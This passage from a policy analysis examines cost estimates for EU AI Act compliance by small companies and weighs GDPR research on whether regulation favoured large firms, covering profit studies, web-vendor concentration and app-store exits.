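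| The study's rate applied to R&D | €611,000 | 2.7% |
| Software fees plus 4% of R&D | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with help from publicly funded centres | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The first method repeats CDI's error for a single company by treating all its revenue as spending on new high-risk AI. Pellegrino and colleagues considered the result hardly feasible and preferred the third method, which estimates €146,400 a year for software, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for conformity assessment.

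The €301,200 is only partly independent support for a cost of several hundred thousand euros, because nearly half of the software fees are the same study's €71,400 for maintaining a QMS. Pellegrino and colleagues treat this as the yearly price of a software platform, but in the study it covers an audit and an employee's salary. Their 4% is the middle of a range of 2–6%, and varying it alone would put the total anywhere from about €232,000 to €370,000.

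Their preferred method also leaves out the one-off cost of setting up infrastructure. If the company had no QMS, adding the study's set-up, training and documentation costs for the QMS and security system would bring the first-year cost to roughly €416,000–496,000. This is more than CDI's figure, but for a much larger company it would be only about 2% of revenue, against 4% in Mueller's example.

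Pellegrino and colleagues also pointed out that Renda and colleagues had not priced the risk management system that the draft Act required providers to set up and maintain. Intellera left it out as well, to keep the results comparable, so both estimates are too low in this respect.

### What relief do small companies now get?

The draft Act offered small companies priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under an authority's supervision. Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act and How We Could Make it Even Better*, doubted that many would benefit. They thought sandboxes could be useful to start-ups in fields such as health and public safety, but that other SMEs would gain more from compliance software than from occasional official advice. Haataja heads Saidot, which sells AI governance software, and so has an interest in this argument.

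The Act as adopted in 2024 went further. The Irish government's *AI Act SME Test* (2025) lists a simplified form for technical documentation, lower maximum penalties and a duty on notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens on small companies. The Commission must also regularly assess SMEs' certification and compliance costs and work with governments to reduce them. But according to the same assessment, SMEs with high-risk products would bear costs similar to those of large companies.

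The concession most relevant to the €400,000 is the option to use a simplified QMS. At first, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could use one, and only if they had no partner or linked businesses, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 63* explains. Neither Mueller's company nor the study's would normally have qualified. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union extended the option to all SMEs, which generally have fewer than 250 employees.

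A simpler QMS could reduce the cost a great deal, because setting up and overseeing the QMS makes up more than half of the study's first-year cost for a 100-person company without one, and about three-quarters if the company does its own conformity check. It is unclear how much of this a simpler QMS would save. The Omnibus requires a QMS to be proportionate to the size of the company, but providers must still maintain the rigour needed for their systems to comply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) listed guidelines on which parts companies may simplify as future work.

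The Omnibus also gives some help to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026) puts the limits at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, had lobbied for the change. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), small mid-caps can now use the simplified documentation form and get priority access to sandboxes and tailored limits on penalties.

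For a company that already sells a high-risk system, timing may matter more than any of this. A company that lawfully puts a system on the market before the new duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company with one stable product might therefore pay nothing for years, though a start-up that constantly rebuilds its software would benefit much less.

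The European Commission projected that its Omnibus proposal would save €297–433 million. That total covers public authorities as well as businesses, so we can't tell from it how much a small provider would save. The Commission relied mainly on internal analysis and consultations, including a panel in which 106 SMEs gave written responses. There appears to be no public data yet on what companies have spent on a QMS for the Act.

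## Does the GDPR's record show that the AI Act would favour large companies?

CDI also compared the AI Act to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. In a 2022 CDI commentary, *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR*, Mueller argued that complex laws like the GDPR make it harder for new companies to enter digital markets, and so increase the market share of large incumbents. He expected the AI Act, which would also impose many new obligations, to do similar damage. CEPS did not discuss the GDPR in its reply to CDI.

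The GDPR probably hurt small technology companies more than large ones, and at least one market became more concentrated for a few months after the GDPR took effect. Mueller's concern is therefore reasonable. But the best evidence on concentration comes from markets that depend on sharing personal data, and the AI Act works differently, so the GDPR's record is a weak basis for predicting the AI Act's effect.

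### The profit study that Mueller cited

Mueller's figures come from Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a working paper by three economists at Oxford. They used the accounts of about 392,000 companies with patents, in 61 countries, for 2011–2020. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of output sold to the EU in 2010. They then tested whether profits fell more after 2018 in the industries that sold more to the EU. The average fall was about 8%. Mueller reported these results by company size:

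| | Small companies | Large companies | Is the gap statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 8.5% | 7.9% | No |
| IT services | 12.5% | 4.6% | Yes |

Mueller wrote that "the main burden falls on SMEs". Chen and colleagues drew the same conclusion, but across all industries the gap in profits is so small that it could easily be due to chance. They did find a statistically significant gap in sales, of just under one percentage point. They also counted companies with up to 499 employees as small, which is twice the EU's limit for an SME. Mueller described the results as losses for European businesses, though only about 5% of the companies were from the EU. He also claimed that small IT companies suffered twice as much as small companies elsewhere, but by his own figures it was about one and a half times as much.

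The gap within IT is better evidence for his argument, because it is large and IT is the industry closest to AI. But the paper does not show that large technology companies gained anything. It estimates that their profits fell too, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

The 8% estimate is also implausibly large. It implies that a company lost about 1.25% of its profits for every 1% of output that its industry sold to the EU. If sales to the EU are about as profitable as other sales, the company would have lost less by leaving the EU market.

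In the journal version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), Frey and Presidente reported much smaller effects. They dropped EU companies from the main analysis, to avoid confusing the GDPR's effects with those of other changes in the EU economy, and counted only sales to consumers. This left 276,638 companies in 31 countries. Across all industries, they found no significant effect on profits or sales. In information and communication technology, profits fell by 2.1% among the companies most exposed to EU consumers, while sales did not change. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 8%, because the two versions measure exposure differently. Still, the main results no longer show the general fall in profits that Mueller emphasised.

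The published article gives some support to the claim about small companies. When Frey and Presidente measured size by employees, small companies did about two percentage points worse than large ones. When they used total assets, only small companies had a significant loss, and when they used sales, there was no difference. They urged caution about these results because their database contains too few small companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the article as evidence that the burden fell disproportionately on smaller firms, but leaves out this warning.

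The losses may also have been temporary. Frey and Presidente found no significant effect on profits from 2019 onwards, and the GDPR raised companies' one-off expenses but not their operating expenses. They concluded that most of the cost was temporary. This is plausible, but they had only about half as much data for 2019 as for earlier years, which makes a continuing effect harder to detect. Companies' wage bills also rose, and a data protection officer's salary is a recurring cost.

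### Did markets become more concentrated?

Small companies can lose profits without losing market share. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) looked at market share more directly in *Privacy & market concentration*, a study of the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Software that appeared to be a user in France visited each of 27,303 popular websites up to 14 times between May and December 2018 and recorded which vendors each site used.

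| Change since just before the GDPR applied | After one week | At the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among vendors | +17% | back to the earlier level |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Three-quarters of the fall in vendor use occurred within days of the deadline, so the GDPR very probably caused it. The later figures are harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, because the GDPR also affected how sites outside the EU treated European visitors. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so vendor use could return to its earlier level and still be lower than it would have been without the GDPR. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end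 of 2020, and some websites may have gone back to their old vendors when they saw little risk of punishment.

This is good evidence that a privacy law can help the largest companies, but it isn't clear that fixed costs were the reason. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the websites chose to keep large vendors because these offered better products or less legal risk. A small vendor could therefore have lost customers even if it had complied with the GDPR at no cost.

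*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) summarises work by Peukert and colleagues, who also found that websites used fewer trackers while the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining most. But it includes a comparison of EU and US publishers in which the EU publishers cut cookie-based tracking by 27.4% with no significant effect on their content or on how much people used their sites.

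The effects on websites themselves lasted longer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which covers 6,387 websites in 24 industries, found that weekly visits were down by 4.9% three months after the GDPR began to apply and by 10.0% after 18 months. The smallest sites were among those that lost most, though nearly a quarter of all sites gained. Visits fell further as enforcement increased. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) also found that traffic shifted towards popular sites. The shift was strongest in the first three to nine months but was still present after 18 months.

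### Did the GDPR drive out a third of apps?

The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell by nearly as much, so the losses included apps that people would have wanted. Janßen and colleagues attributed both the disappearances and the fall in new apps to the GDPR, and estimated that it would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

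Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, and by another half a million by the end of April. Apple's App Store had no comparable drop, losing about 8% of its apps before the GDPR and about 10% in the quarters after it.

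The GDPR applied to apps in Apple's store too, which makes it an imperfect comparison. But if the law had made a third of Google's apps unviable, many of Apple's should also have disappeared, so the estimate for exits is probably much too high. The fall in new apps is also uncertain, since Google had tightened its review process and changed how its store recommended apps.

The GDPR drove some apps off the market. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had left the market, so the effect may have been larger. But neither the survey nor the study's count of apps compares small developers with large ones, so the study doesn't show whether the GDPR favoured large companies.

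### How far the research agrees

Reviews of the wider literature mostly support Mueller on the GDPR itself. Yun's 2024 review, *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, covered 31 studies and concluded that the law had increased market concentration, reduced start-up activity and cost small firms disproportionately. Johnson's 2023 review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that the literature had "largely—though not universally" documented harms to firms, including harm to competition. Johnson, who also led the study of web vendors, warned that a suitable comparison group is hard to find.

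These studies are not a representative sample of the economy. CNIL (2025), the French data protection regulator, pointed out that most of them examine the digital economy or advertising technology, where the GDPR has especially strong effects because companies depend on personal data. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in defending it, but the studies above fit its description. Only the study of profits covers industries well beyond the digital economy, and its published version found no significant average effect.

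### Why a fixed cost need not increase concentration

Suppose a law adds a fixed cost of €100,000 a year to selling one product, and two companies both make a 15% profit on their sales of it:

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales of the product | €1 million | €20 million |
| Fixed cost as a share of sales | 10% | 0.5% |
| Profit before the law | €150,000 | €3 million |
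| Profit after the law | €50,000 | €2.9 million |

The small company loses two-thirds of its profit and the large one loses about 3%. This is unequal, but it does not by itself change anyone's market share. If the market consists of the large company and ten such small ones, the large company has 67% of sales. All ten small companies still make a profit, so they may all stay in the market, and the large company's share would remain at 67%.

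If three of the small companies leave and all their customers move to the large company, its share rises to 77%. If those customers move to the other small companies, its share stays at 67%. Lower profits could also discourage new companies from entering, which would increase concentration more slowly. To predict the outcome, we would need to know how profitable the small companies are and where their customers would go. Neither CDI nor the Commission estimated this for the markets that the AI Act regulates.

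The GDPR's costs were not entirely fixed either. Renda and colleagues' supporting study put the cost of GDPR compliance at €33,000–49,500 for a company with 100 employees. Frey and Presidente cite a PwC estimate that some companies spent more than €10 million a year. Large companies generally have more data and systems to check.

### Would the AI Act work in the same way?

The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, but the AI Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Any increase in concentration would therefore be more likely in particular markets, such as hiring software, than across the whole AI industry.

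Within those markets, however, the AI Act could be a bigger obstacle than the GDPR. Setting up a quality management system would cost a 100-person company €193,000–330,000, several times the supporting study's figure for GDPR compliance. Renda and colleagues expected a law limited to high-risk AI to have only a moderate effect on small companies, but they still worried about this barrier to entry. A law can have little effect on small companies in general and still seriously harm the few it covers.

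The two laws also affect companies differently. The GDPR makes personal data more expensive to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that Demirer and colleagues found EU companies stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than comparable US companies. The AI Act mainly requires companies to document and check their products. Under the GDPR, concentration rose among web vendors because businesses stopped sharing data with small suppliers, and the AI Act gives them no comparable reason to do so.

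Something similar could still happen if buyers of high-risk AI prefer well-known providers because they seem legally safer. But a conformity assessment could reassure buyers about a small provider they have never heard of. The draft's requirements for training data could also favour large companies. ITIF (2021) summarised them as requiring datasets that are "complete, representative, and free of errors", which a company with many customers may find easier to collect.

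The AI Act is stricter than the GDPR for new companies because of when they must comply. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, many websites continued to use vendors before obtaining their visitors' consent, and regulators did little about it. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk AI system must complete its conformity assessment before it can sell the system, so a start-up has to pay for compliance before it earns anything from the product. The exemption for systems already on the market also favours existing companies over new ones, whatever their size. The simplified quality management system now available to SMEs should offset some of the disadvantage for small entrants.

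*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the GDPR evidence on small companies and innovation as "weak, inconclusive", yet still predicts that the AI Act will make the EU market harder to enter. Companies that succeed there might then have more secure profits, and the market could become less innovative over time. This argument is better than Mueller's because it starts from the Act's own costs, though it too is a prediction.

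Mueller also compared how the Commission had estimated the costs of the two laws. In its impact assessment for the GDPR, the Commission had forecast savings of €2.3 billion a year. In 2012 the UK's Ministry of Justice concluded that the Commission had overestimated the benefits and left out important compliance costs. Mueller argued that the Commission had repeated the mistake with the AI Act, and the Commission's omission of quality management systems supports his argument. But the ministry's assessment was also a forecast, made six years before the GDPR applied, so it does not show how far the Commission's estimate was from the actual cost.
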